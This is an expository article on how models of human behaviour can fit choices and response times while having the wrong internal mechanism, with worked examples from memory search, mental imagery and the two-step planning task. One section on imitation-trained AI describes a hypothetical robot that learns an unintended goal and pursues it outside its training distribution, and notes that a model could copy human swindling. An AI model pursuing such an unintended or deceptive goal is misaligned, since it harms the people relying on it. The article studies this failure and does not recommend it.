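# Behaviorally accurate human models with the wrong internal mechanism

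## What a good fit to human behaviour can and cannot show

Models of human behaviour are equations or computer programs that predict what people will choose, say or remember in a given situation. Psychologists build them mainly to find out how the mind works. Engineers now also train neural networks on records of human behaviour to build systems that act as people do. In both fields, a model can predict people's behaviour accurately even if its mechanism, the internal process that turns inputs into behaviour, differs from theirs.

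### Fitting a model and scoring it

A cognitive model is a guess at a mechanism, precise enough to yield numbers. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, illustrate the craft with a person who chooses again and again between two slot machines. One machine pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%, and the person has to find out which is which. One candidate model, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, keeps a running value V for each machine. After each play it moves the value of the chosen machine some way towards the reward r, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

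new V = old V + α × (r − old V)

The learning rate α sets how far the value moves. A second rule turns values into choices by making the probability of choosing a machine proportional to exp(β × V). With β at zero the model picks at random, and with a large β it nearly always picks the machine with the higher value. A rival model, the choice kernel, tracks how often the person has recently chosen each machine and tends to repeat those choices, regardless of reward.

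Researchers fit a model by searching for the parameter values (here α and β) that make the person's actual choices most probable. Behavioural fit is how much probability the fitted model gives to those choices. Researchers usually score it with the negative log-likelihood, which here is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each observed choice. A lower score means a better fit. The following three trials use invented numbers and natural logarithms.

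| Trial | Person chose | Model 1: probability of that choice | Minus log | Model 2: probability of that choice | Minus log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | right | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 3 | left | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Average | | | 0.41 | | 0.80 |

Both models favoured the left machine on every trial and were right twice, so they made the same number of correct guesses. Model 2 scores worse because it was nearly certain on the trial it got wrong. Its score is also worse than the 0.69 a coin flip would get.

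A model with enough parameters can fit any data. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, each set to whatever the person chose. This model fits those choices perfectly but can't predict new ones. Researchers therefore fit a model on one part of the data and score it on another part, called the held-out data.

Even a perfect model could not predict people perfectly, since people vary. The noise ceiling is the best prediction score possible given that variation. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, estimated one for a task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Thirty people judged the same 1,000 triplets, and across all people and triplets, a person's answer matched the majority answer of the other 29 people 67.8% of the time. A model that gets two in three right, where guessing gets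 one in three, therefore has very little left to gain. Most experiments lack such repeated judgements, and then, as Wilson and Collins point out, the best possible likelihood is unknown. Raw scores also depend on how randomly the subject behaves. In one of Wilson and Collins's simulations, a model was worse at predicting choices simulated from that same model than at predicting those of a learner that could not see the stimuli, because that learner behaved less randomly.

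### Same outputs, same process

A good score on held-out choices shows that a model's outputs resemble a person's, but does not by itself show that the steps in between do too. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, gives the standard terms for this distinction, citing the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for the same input. They are strongly equivalent if, in addition, every intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and the corresponding states occur in the same order.

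Buller takes an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and one would naturally suppose that it copies its input. For 6 it returns 126. The rule turns out to be

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

The product is zero for every input from 1 to 5 and 120 at 6. Suppose the programmer then explains that the last step is "+ (2n − n)" instead of "+ n". The output is the same for every input, but the machine goes through different steps. Flanagan accepted both versions as explanations. Buller objects that they are incompatible accounts of which states the machine goes through. His objection seems right if the question is about mechanism.

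For somebody who only wants to know what the machine will do next, though, the programmer's correction makes no difference, but the difference between copying and the long product matters a great deal, and testing on 1 to 5 would never reveal it. Both are cases of mimicry, in which two models with different mechanisms behave the same or nearly the same on some set of tests. The machine's behaviour on new inputs can be a surprise only when the agreement is limited to the tested inputs.

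### Why a good fit is weak evidence about mechanism

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue against psychologists' common practice of treating a close fit as support for a theory. A reader cannot tell from the fit alone which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those outcomes out, or whether any other outcome was likely in the first place. For example, fitting a rising learning curve adds little support for a theory that can fit any rising curve, if nobody expected people to get worse with practice. Roberts and Pashler could find no theory in the history of psychology that rested mainly on good fits and led to demonstrable progress. They recommend that researchers work out which results a theory rules out, and then ask whether plausible alternative results would have contradicted it.

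Testing on held-out data answers part of this complaint, because a model that overfits the noise in one sample predicts the next one badly. But it can't distinguish between models that make the same predictions. Gamboa's *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds* describes a 1960 study in which the psychologist Paul Hoffman gave people nine facts about each of 100 persons, including a high school rating and the mother's education, and asked them to judge each person's intelligence. A weighted sum of the facts predicted the judgements accurately. It is much less clear whether anyone was computing a weighted sum, and Hoffman was careful not to claim that they were. Rules of thumb, some of which use fewer of the facts, can fit data from such tasks as well or better.

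Response times carry some information about the steps between input and output, but Gamboa's main example suggests they may not be enough to distinguish between mechanisms. In the drift-diffusion model of quick two-way decisions, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, which determines the choice. A competing Bayesian model generates predictions about the possible stimuli, compares them with the noisy input, and updates the probability of each alternative until a decision rule picks one. The two models describe different mental processes, but under certain assumptions a researcher can use the fitted parameters of one to calculate parameters at which the other predicts the same choices and the same distribution of response times.

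The philosopher Carrie Figdor, whom Gamboa argues against, holds that when one model fits the behaviour of both people and fruit flies, this is strong evidence that both make decisions by the process the model describes. Gamboa replies that if the fit does not establish the process in people, it can hardly establish that flies share it. Gamboa concludes only that existing data are not enough to choose between the models, though other considerations may be. For instance, the Bayesian model's developers argue in its favour that it specifies how sensory input becomes evidence, which the drift-diffusion model leaves out.

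### Model recovery

Before running an experiment, researchers can use a check called model recovery to see whether its data could distinguish between their candidate models.

1. Pick the candidate models, with parameter values in the range that real people show.
2. Use one model to generate artificial choices in the planned experiment.
3. Fit every candidate to those choices from scratch, as if they came from people, and note which one scores best.
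4. Repeat many times, and then do the same with each of the other models as the generator.

The results go into a table called a confusion matrix. Suppose that models A and B each generate 100 data sets, with these invented results:

| | A scores best | B scores best |
|---|---|---|
| A generated the data | 40 | 60 |
| B generated the data | 5 | 95 |

B usually wins even on data that A generated, so an experimenter who tests real people and finds that B wins has learned rather little. A generated the data for 60 of B's 155 wins, so if the two models were equally plausible at the start, the chance that B is the true one is 95 in 155, or about 61%. A win for A would be stronger evidence, because the chance that A is the true model would then be 40 in 45, or about 89%. Wilson and Collins call the table of these reversed probabilities the inversion matrix. In their simulation of five slot-machine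 models, the most complex model won on only 30% of the data sets it had generated, but when it won, it was the true source 97% of the time.

A model with the wrong mechanism can predict held-out data better than the model that generated the data. The true model's parameters also have to be estimated from a limited number of noisy choices, and a rival that is simpler, or just easier to fit, can reach a good approximation with fewer of them. More data does not always solve this problem. In simulations with twenty vision networks, Avitan and Golan recovered the true one less than 80% of the time even with millions of trials. Recovery also depends on the choice of test items. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports higher recovery with stimuli picked to make the candidate models disagree than with stimuli picked at random.

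Recovery is also a best case, since the true model is on the list by construction. With real people it almost certainly is not.

A further check is to let the fitted model make its own choices. *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, 2017) separates a model's ability to predict data from its ability to generate the behaviour. In an example from the paper, retold by Wilson and Collins, an artificial learner plays a game in which the good option turns bad partway through. One candidate model repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. The other is a choice kernel, which predicts choices from past choices and ignores reward. The choice kernel gets the better score because the learner mostly repeats itself and the model receives the learner's real past choices as input on every trial. When the choice kernel plays the game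 on its own, it never reacts to the reversal.

The same method can show where in a process a mechanism operates. Palminteri and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sorted sequences of 2 to 16 tilted images into two categories, with some inconsistency. One model put the noise in the final response, and the other put it in the reasoning before the response. Each had a single noise parameter. In simulations, noise in the response made choices equally variable at every sequence length, while noise in the reasoning made them more variable as sequences got longer, as people's choices did in the experiment.

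### Systems trained to imitate

Engineers use the psychologists' score to train neural networks to imitate people. In imitation training, they collect examples of what people did in many situations and adjust a network until it gives high probability to those actions. This is called behavioural cloning when the examples pair a situation with an action, such as a view of the road with a driver's turn of the wheel. Next-word prediction, the first stage in training a large language model, has the same form. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the word (or piece of a word) that the writer put next. In both cases, training typically reduces the negative log-likelihood. An imitation-trained system is thus a model of human behaviour, but nobody specified its mechanism. Training produces some mechanism that fits the examples, and everything above about what a fit leaves open applies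 to it.

The training distribution is the range of situations, with their frequencies, from which the examples came. Held-out examples usually come from the same distribution. Distribution shift occurs when the system later encounters situations that were rare or absent in training, and an out-of-distribution test creates such situations on purpose. The shift can come from changes in the world or from the system's own actions. For example, good drivers seldom drift towards the verge, so their records contain few examples of steering back. A small error can therefore carry a model trained to imitate them into situations where it has had little training and makes more errors. A language model has a similar problem when it continues its own text instead of a person's, as did the choice kernel when it had to play alone.

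How a model behaves after a shift in its inputs depends on the mechanism it learned in training. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) discuss image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs but label an obvious panda a gibbon after a change to the pixels that people cannot see. They observe that researchers readily take a match with human data as a sign that a network does what people do, but seldom take such a failure as a sign that it does not. Very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so Guest and Martin regard a match as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a network does what people do.

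A system can mislabel a panda without having a goal. Saying that a system has a goal means that, across a range of situations, the best way to predict its actions is to assume it will do whatever leads to a certain outcome. One can test this by blocking the system's usual route to that outcome and seeing whether it finds another. Having a goal in this sense doesn't imply feelings or awareness.

Suppose a robot is trained on records of warehouse workers carrying boxes to a loading door, and a green lamp hangs above the door in every record. The lamp's position is a shortcut, a regularity that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. "Go to the door" and "go to the lamp" predict the same actions throughout the records, much as copying and the long product agreed on 1 to 5. If somebody then moves the lamp to a cupboard, a worker would still walk to the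 door. If the robot stops or runs into a shelf, it has only failed. But if it carries the box to the cupboard, going round obstacles to get there, then the aim of reaching the lamp, which no worker had, explains its behaviour.

An alien goal is one that the imitated people did not have and that explains what an imitator does outside its training distribution. A harmful goal need not be alien. Liars and thieves wrote some of the text that language models learn from, so a model that swindles someone as they would has copied a human goal.

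The robot went wrong because its records were consistent with two goals, and training happened to lead to the one no worker had. Theorems about inferring goals from behaviour bear on how often records leave this kind of ambiguity. Whether training then leads to the wrong goal depends on which mechanisms it favours among those that fit the records. Psychologists have long dealt with data that fit two mechanisms equally well, and with the tests that eventually separated them. Researchers still dispute when a system trained on human behaviour at large scale could match people throughout its training distribution but pursue an alien goal outside it.

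## Memory search, one item at a time or all at once

Psychology's clearest case of mimicry concerns how people check a short list held in memory. They might compare a new item with the remembered ones one at a time (serial search) or all at once (parallel search). The two mechanisms can produce exactly the same response times.

### Sternberg's straight line

The dispute began with an experiment in Sternberg's *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966). Eight students each saw a series of one to six digits, with each digit shown for 1.2 seconds. After a two-second delay, a test digit appeared, and the student pulled one lever if it had been in the series and another if it had not. Students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so the useful measure was how long they took to respond.

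The average response time rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the number of digits in the series, at about 397 milliseconds plus 38 for each digit. Six other students, who kept the same list in mind for many trials in a row, produced nearly the same slope. Sternberg took the 38 milliseconds to be the time for one comparison, and the 397 to cover everything else, such as seeing the digit and moving the hand. If so, people scan 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as they can silently say the digits' names.

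Sternberg also concluded that the search runs to the end of the list even after finding a match. If it stopped at the match, a list of s digits would need s comparisons when the test digit was absent but only (s + 1)/2 on average when it was present, so the line for "yes" answers would be half as steep as the line for "no" answers. The two slopes were about equal for lists of two to six digits. Sternberg pointed out that continuing after a match could save time if checking for a match is slow and interrupts the scan.

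He considered parallel search too. A longer list can slow a parallel search, because the response has to wait for the slowest comparison, and a longer list is more likely to contain a slow one. But each extra digit then adds less than the one before. Suppose that comparisons take 38 milliseconds on average and that their durations are exponential, meaning that a comparison still running is equally likely to finish in the next instant however long it has run. The average search times in milliseconds are then:

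| Digits in memory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 38 | 76 | 114 | 152 | 190 | 228 |
| Parallel, independent | 38 | 57 | 70 | 79 | 87 | 93 |

Other distributions of durations give other curves, so Sternberg used a mathematical upper limit on how fast the longest of several independent durations can grow as their number increases. His students' response times grew faster than that limit. But the limit assumes that a comparison takes no longer when five others run at the same time.

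### Townsend's counterexample

That assumption is easy to doubt, because people often slow down when they do several things at once. Townsend (1990) recounts in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that several psychologists soon noticed that a parallel search with limited capacity could produce Sternberg's straight line. Townsend's own work in the early 1970s showed that each kind of search could produce the same line as the other, which can be seen with just two items.

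Suppose that a search working at full capacity completes comparisons at rate u, so one comparison takes 1/u on average, and that durations are again exponentially distributed.

1. The serial search picks one of the two items at random. It finishes that comparison after 1/u on average and the other after a further 1/u.
2. The parallel search divides its capacity, so each comparison runs at rate u/2 and would take 2/u on average if nothing changed. But the rate at which one or the other finishes is u/2 + u/2 = u, so the first finish comes after 1/u on average.
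3. The parallel search then gives the freed capacity to the remaining item, whose rate rises to u. Since an exponential duration does not depend on the time already spent, that comparison needs a further 1/u on average.

The two intervals have the same distributions in both searches, and each item is equally likely to finish first. The searches are weakly but not strongly equivalent. More data from the same task would not distinguish them, and neither would knowing whether the search stops at a match, because any stopping rule gives the same response times in both. With n items running at u/n each, the parallel search takes n/u on average, and if 1/u is 38 milliseconds, this gives Sternberg's line.

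Townsend concluded that a rising line indicates only that capacity is limited. A flat line is much better evidence of parallel search, because a serial search could produce one only by speeding up each comparison in proportion to the length of the list. He complained that psychologists in 1990 still took rising lines as evidence of serial search, often because they thought it the simpler explanation. But in some search tasks the line flattens with practice, and Townsend thought parallel search explained this more simply, since the search would need to gain capacity but not change from serial to parallel.

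### Anderson's general argument

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that the problem was much wider. Psychologists were then debating whether people store visual images in a picture-like form or as propositions, abstract statements about what is where. Anderson argued that nobody can test a representation by itself, because a theory predicts behaviour only when it also specifies the processes that use the representation, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

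The proof is short. Let E be the process that encodes a stimulus S as an internal state, T the process that transforms one state into another, and D the process that turns a state into a response. Now take a rival representation, and suppose that a function f translates every state of the original into its own distinct state of the rival, while f⁻¹ translates back. For any state J of the rival, define new processes:

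E\*(S) = f(E(S))

T\*(J) = f(T(f⁻¹(J)))

D\*(J) = D(f⁻¹(J))

At each step the rival translates back, does what the original would do, and translates the result forward. The translations cancel, so D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) equals D(T(E(S))), and both models give the same response to every stimulus.

The equations specify only what each process must achieve, so the mind may be able to use a simpler process instead of constantly translating back and forth, which would be odd. In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, the mind holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. In a propositional theory, it holds a list of the letter's lines, lengths and angles, and changes only the numbers for orientation, a little at a time. More tilt means more steps in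 either theory, so both predict the same response times. Anderson concluded that behaviour could not settle which theory was right and that only decisive physiological data might. He still saw a point in modelling, because no existing theory fitted all the results on imagery, and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes all its mimics.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support this conclusion. One assumption he rejected was that an invertible function connects the states of competing theories. If one representation discards details that the other keeps, the first cannot be translated back into the second, and the theories may predict different errors. Pylyshyn also criticised Anderson in 1979, and Anderson answered both critics that year in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery*. Pylyshyn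 returned to the subject of response times in *Rules and Representations* (1988). Suppose two theories predict the same response times, but one calculates them from an equation while in the other they follow from the number of operations performed. He argued that psychologists would prefer the second, so they do not treat the two as equivalent.

Pylyshyn did find a weak point in the general proof. To keep pace with the original, the rival has to translate, transform and translate again in the time the original needs for the transformation alone, and Anderson simply allowed it to work faster. The objection has less force against the letter example, where response time in both theories depends on a number of steps that are merely assumed to be small. Anderson's theorem seems right as long as theorists may choose any processes at any speed. It leaves open whether an experimenter can find good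 reasons to limit that choice. Anderson mentioned serial versus parallel search as another question that behaviour might be unable to decide, and psychologists did find such a limit there.

### Slowing each comparison separately

Sternberg varied the number of items. The later method keeps the number at two and varies how hard each comparison is. It assumes selective influence, which means that making one item harder slows the comparison for that item and leaves the other alone. Each item can be slow (l, for low speed) or fast (h, for high speed), which gives four conditions: ll, lh, hl and hh. For each condition, the survivor function S(t) is the proportion of trials on which the person has not yet responded at time t. The survivor interaction contrast combines the four:

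SIC(t) = [S_ll(t) − S_lh(t)] − [S_hl(t) − S_hh(t)]

It measures how much the effect of slowing the second item depends on whether the first is slow or fast. When the test item was absent, both comparisons have to finish before the person can answer "no".

In a serial search, the two durations add up. Slowing the second item therefore adds the same average time however fast the first is, and the contrast between the four average response times is zero. The full SIC curve is more informative than the averages. Early on, the SIC is negative because only the condition with two fast items has produced many responses. It later becomes positive because only the condition with two slow items still has many unfinished trials. The curve is S-shaped, with equal areas below and above zero.

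In a parallel search with independent comparisons, the chance that both have finished by time t is the product of their separate chances, F₁(t) × F₂(t). Substituting this into the formula gives

SIC(t) = −[F₁h(t) − F₁l(t)] × [F₂h(t) − F₂l(t)]

A fast comparison is always at least as likely as a slow one to have finished, so neither bracket is ever negative and the SIC is never positive. The predictions change if one finished comparison is enough for a response, as when every item in memory matches the test item:

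| Search | Both comparisons must finish | One comparison is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | negative, then positive, with equal areas | zero throughout |
| Parallel, independent | negative | positive |

None of these patterns depends on exponential durations, or on how much a comparison slows down when another runs at the same time. The straight line lacks this advantage, because an independent parallel search can produce the same line if it slows down by the right amount as the list grows.

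Townsend's counterexample still goes undetected when both comparisons must finish. Suppose each comparison needs a certain amount of work. If the search always works at full capacity, both comparisons are done when the total work is done, whether the search took them in turn or divided its capacity between them. The shared search's response times therefore match the serial ones in all four conditions. It goes undetected because it violates selective influence. An easier first item frees its capacity sooner, which speeds up the second comparison. If one comparison is enough, the two searches no longer match. With equal shares and exponential durations, the shared search gives a positive curve where the serial search gives zero.

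Experimenters in Belgrade applied the method to Sternberg's task with five participants, who completed up to 44 blocks of 128 trials each. On each trial, a participant memorised two made-up syllables, such as NAM and SAV, and then judged whether a third, the test item, was one of them. People reject a syllable faster when it sounds unlike the test item, so when the test item was VAS, NAM was a fast comparison and SAV was a slow one. The test item came either 0.7 or 2 seconds after the pair. The table gives the contrast between average response times, in milliseconds, on trials where the right answer was "no". Asterisks mark values that differ reliably from zero.

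| Participant | 0.7-second delay | 2-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11 | −7 |
| 2 | −5 | −21\* |
| 3 | −37\* | −43\* |
| 4 | 15 | −27\* |
| 5 | −10 | −36\* |

Participant 1 had S-shaped curves at both delays, as a serial search predicts, and participant 3 had negative curves at both, as a parallel search predicts. The other three went from roughly S-shaped curves at the short delay to mostly negative ones at the long delay. Participant 4's short-delay curve fitted the serial pattern poorly, because it had more area above zero than below. The experimenters printed the contrast for that curve as −15, but a curve with more area above zero implies a positive contrast. When they averaged over all five people, the individual differences disappeared and the data looked serial.

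The negative curves are the stronger evidence, because neither a serial search nor Townsend's shared-capacity search produces them under this manipulation. An average contrast near zero may only mean that there were too few trials to detect a small effect, and even a clear S shape fits the shared-capacity search as well as the serial one. At the long delay, which matches the one Sternberg used, four of the five people appear to have searched in parallel. This counts against his interpretation of the straight line, although results from five people remembering two syllables can hardly settle how people search six digits. Sternberg reviewed the alternatives in 2016 and still judged a serial search through the whole list to be the best explanation, according to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*.

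### Recording from inside

Anderson hoped that physiology would reveal more than behaviour, but warned that brain data usually need a longer chain of inference. Accumulator models, which include the drift-diffusion model, illustrate both points. Raising the threshold that the evidence must reach has exactly the same effect on choices and response times as lowering every starting level by the same amount, because only the distance between start and threshold matters. Recording neurons that track the evidence could distinguish the two changes, since a higher threshold means more activity at the moment of response, while a lower starting level means less activity at the start.

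Simulations of such models confirm that neural activity can distinguish some mechanisms that predict identical behaviour. They also show that different mechanisms can produce very similar activity, partly because evidence builds up noisily. If evidence arrives more slowly, noisy activity takes longer to rise visibly above its resting level, which can look like a later start. These results support fitting models to behaviour and neural activity together rather than relying on either alone.

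Brain scans add a difficulty because each measurement pools the activity of many neurons. A neuron's tuning curve describes how strongly it responds to a range of stimuli, such as lines at different angles. When someone sees the same stimulus twice, the pooled response is usually weaker the second time. All the neurons might be firing less, or each might be responding to a narrower range of angles. Either change would lower the total. In a 2025 Nature Communications paper, Wolff and Rademaker described a case of mimicry in inferring neural tuning.

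Simulating the candidate mechanisms can still narrow them down. *Forward models demonstrate that repetition suppression is best modelled by local neural scaling* (2018) compares twelve explanations of why the response to a stimulus is weaker the second time. Neurons' tuning curves could shrink, narrow, shift towards the repeated stimulus or shift away from it, and each change could affect all neurons equally, mainly those that prefer stimuli close to the repeated one, or mainly those that prefer distant ones. The model that fit best had tuning curves shrink most in neurons that prefer stimuli close to the repeated one.

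## Planning or habit in the two-step task

A driver who takes the usual road home may have compared the routes, or may just be repeating what has worked before. On most days both processes lead to the same road. Reinforcement learning, the theory of learning from reward, describes two kinds of learner. A model-free learner stores one value for each action and adjusts it after each outcome. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what each result is worth, and calculates the value of an action when it has to choose. Psychologists usually treat model-free learning as a model of habit and model-based learning as a model of planning towards a goal. The two-step task is meant to distinguish habit learners from planners by their choices.

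### Winning by the unusual route

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), 17 people played 201 rounds of a game for money. Each round began with a choice between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A led to, say, a blue screen 70% of the time and a pink screen 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more symbols, and the one the player picked either paid out or did not. Each of these four symbols had its own chance of paying out, which drifted separately between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep learning. They knew that A and B each led mostly to one screen and that these odds were fixed, but they had to find out which screen each symbol usually led to.

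The informative rounds are those on which a player picks A, lands on the pink screen against the odds, and wins. A habit learner then favors A more, because choosing A was followed by a win. A planner instead places more value on an option on the pink screen, and so favors B, which is more likely to lead there. After a win, a habit learner therefore tends to repeat its first choice whichever screen came up, while a planner tends to repeat it if the screen was the usual one and switch otherwise. This stay-or-switch pattern became a standard signature of planning, and researchers have since looked for it in simulations with Centaur, a language model trained on ten million human choices.

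People showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, but the effect was smaller after the unusual screen. Of the 17 players, 14 reliably showed the effect of winning that marks a habit learner and 10 showed the planner's dependence on the screen, with 7 showing both.

### The equations, and one round in numbers

Daw and colleagues also fitted complete models to the choices. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, give a compact version of the equations. Let x be the symbol chosen first, y the symbol chosen on the coloured screen, and r the payout (1 or 0). The habit learner updates its stored values Q after each round:

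new Q(x) = (1 − α) × Q(x) + α × [Q(y) + λ × (r − Q(y))]

new Q(y) = (1 − α) × Q(y) + α × r

The learning rate α works as in the slot-machine model. The parameter λ determines how the model updates the value of the first choice. At λ = 1 the model uses only the payout, and at λ = 0 it uses only the value that y already had.

The planner learns Q(y) in the same way but stores no values for A and B. It calculates them before each choice, where V is the higher of the two symbol values on a screen:

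P(A) = 0.7 × V(blue) + 0.3 × V(pink)

P(B) = 0.3 × V(blue) + 0.7 × V(pink)

The mixture model computes both values for each symbol and combines them as w × P + (1 − w) × Q. The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure habit learner. All three models turn values into choices with the same exp(β × value) rule as the slot-machine model.

Suppose every value starts at 0.5, with α = 0.5, λ = 0.6, w = 0.4 and β = 5, which are close to Daw and colleagues' typical estimates. The player picks A, lands on pink, and wins.

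1. The habit learner's value for A becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.65. B stays at 0.5.
2. The value of the winning pink symbol becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, so V(pink) is now 0.75 and V(blue) is still 0.5.
3. The planner gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 for A and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675 for B.
4. The mixture gets 0.4 × 0.575 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.62 for A and 0.4 × 0.675 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.57 for B.

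The table shows the chance of choosing A again, calculated from these values. It also includes the case where the same win comes on the blue screen.

| | Habit learner | Planner | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win on blue (usual) | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Win on pink (unusual) | 68% | 38% | 56% |

The median player had a w of 0.39. Summed over all players' choices, the negative log-likelihood was 3,364 for the mixture, 3,418 for the habit learner alone and 3,501 for the planner alone. Statistical tests gave strong evidence for the mixture across the group, although its negative log-likelihood was lower than the habit learner's by less than 0.01 per choice. Tests on individual players supported the mixture over the habit learner for only 5 of the 17.

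Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains during the task. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that neuroscientists associate with model-free learning, followed a blend of the habit learner's and the planner's values, although the researchers had expected it to follow the habit learner's alone. The planner's contribution was larger in people whose choices gave a higher w, which suggests that w measures something real. But the researchers derived the predicted brain signals from the same two models, so the match can't rule out that a different process produced both the choices and the signals.

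### Habits that look like plans

Planning in this task takes effort but doesn't win more rounds than habit. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best possible habit learner won 55.8% of rounds and the best possible planner 55.7%, while choosing at random wins 50%. People will still plan if the game is explained to them, but animals may not. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version, of a kind animal researchers were starting to use. The usual screen comes up 80% of the time, and each screen has only one option. The chance of winning is 80% on one screen and 20% on the other, and these chances swap every 50 rounds. In this version, planners win 64.9% of rounds and habit learners 59.4%.

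The change also made the signature unreliable, because simulated habit learners now seemed to take the screen into account even though they ignored it when they updated A and B. The preferences they held before each round caused this. A habit learner that strongly prefers A usually does so because A is currently the right choice, and the right choice produces many wins on the usual screen and many losses on the unusual one. Those outcomes are therefore more common on rounds where the learner was going to repeat its choice anyway. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice had been the right one removed the false signature. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise found that fairly small changes to the task can make pure habit learners look like planners.

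A better analysis does not distinguish planners from habit learners that represent their situation differently. Akam and colleagues simulated a habit learner that treats the last round's result as a cue, as an animal might treat a light or a tone. It learns separate values for A and B in each of four situations: a win on blue, a win on pink, a loss on blue and a loss on pink. Ordinary model-free updating teaches it to choose A after a win on blue or a loss on pink, and B otherwise. These choices match the planner's signature in its purest form, although the learner never uses information about where A or B leads. An experimenter could still tell the two apart by looking further back, because only the latest round affects this learner's choices, whereas the influence of past rounds on a planner fades gradually.

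Another of their simulated learners also passes this check. It assumes that one screen is currently the good one and tracks the probability that it is pink. If that probability starts at 50%, one win on pink raises it to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%. The learner then follows a fixed rule of choosing B when pink is probably the good screen and A when blue is. In the simpler task, it earned about as much as the planner, and its choices looked very similar to the planner's even when Akam and colleagues examined several earlier rounds.

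Model fitting did distinguish the two learners, since each model gave higher probability to the choices it had generated itself. But the differences were small, and Akam and colleagues had 100,000 simulated rounds from each learner, whereas a human volunteer typically plays about 200. They doubted that such a rule explains most of the human results, because volunteers are less likely to have learned it. Noticing the regularity behind it takes many swaps, and volunteers have usually been told how the game works. They worried more about animals, which train for a long time before the recordings begin. To address this, they suggested occasionally swapping which screen A and B usually lead to. A planner can adjust by relearning the odds, but the rule "if pink is good, choose B" stops working.

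### Plans that look like habits

Conversely, a planner who misunderstands the game might be mistaken for a partial habit learner. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare were using a two-step task to study habits when their players showed an effect of reward that neither a habit learner nor a planner could produce. In their post about the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recount concluding that people had misunderstood the game.

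Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) tested this idea with simulated planners, described in their poster *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* One kind of planner wrongly assumed that choosing a certain first symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came next. Another learned quickly after the usual screen (learning rate 0.8) and slowly after the unusual one (0.2), as someone might if they dismissed unusual rounds as flukes.

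The worked example shows why the second kind of planner is misleading. A win on blue raises V(blue) from 0.5 to 0.9, which puts A ahead of B by 0.16 and makes the planner choose A again 69% of the time. A win on pink raises V(pink) only to 0.6, which puts A behind by 0.04, but the planner still chooses A 45% of the time. On average across the two screens, a win makes the planner more likely to repeat its choice, which is the pattern expected of a habit learner. The standard analyses classified both kinds of planner as mixtures of planning and habit, although neither kind included any habit learning.

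Feher da Silva and Hare gave human players a story in place of the abstract instructions, either about magic carpets or about spaceships, that provided a reason for the unusual transitions. The two versions had 45 participants in total and kept the odds and payouts of the original task. The median w was 0.76 with the carpets and 0.79 with the spaceships, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 among 206 people who had played an abstract version for *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016). The mixture model also failed a test of the kind Palminteri and colleagues recommend. In simulations with its best-fitting parameters, the effects of the last four rounds on its choices differed substantially from those in people. The full study appeared in 2020 as *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*.

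The claim in that title may be too strong. In 2022, psychologists in Madrid gave the magic-carpet instructions to 59 people, whose choices still looked like a mixture of planning and habit. Excluding everyone who had answered any question about the rules incorrectly made little difference. Another 59 people did the task with the symbols in fixed positions, so that each symbol always required the same hand movement. They were somewhat more likely to repeat a rewarded choice, as one would expect if they were forming a real habit, but the evidence for this difference was weak and w hardly changed.

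A low w can also come from planning in larger units. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) considers planners that choose a whole sequence of actions at once. Someone who chooses the sequence "left, then right" and wins has a reason to repeat it, even if the unusual screen came up in between. People playing the two-step task probably have some habits, but w cannot measure how much of their behaviour comes from habit unless the planner in the mixture plans the way they do.

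### Memory and repetition mistaken for learning

Simpler learning tasks have the same problem. Suppose people see a series of images and have to learn by trial and error which of three buttons is correct for each. Someone who remembers which button was last correct for each image will get everything right after a few tries. A habit-learning model will fit these choices well, with a very high estimated learning rate, even though the person was not gradually adjusting any values.

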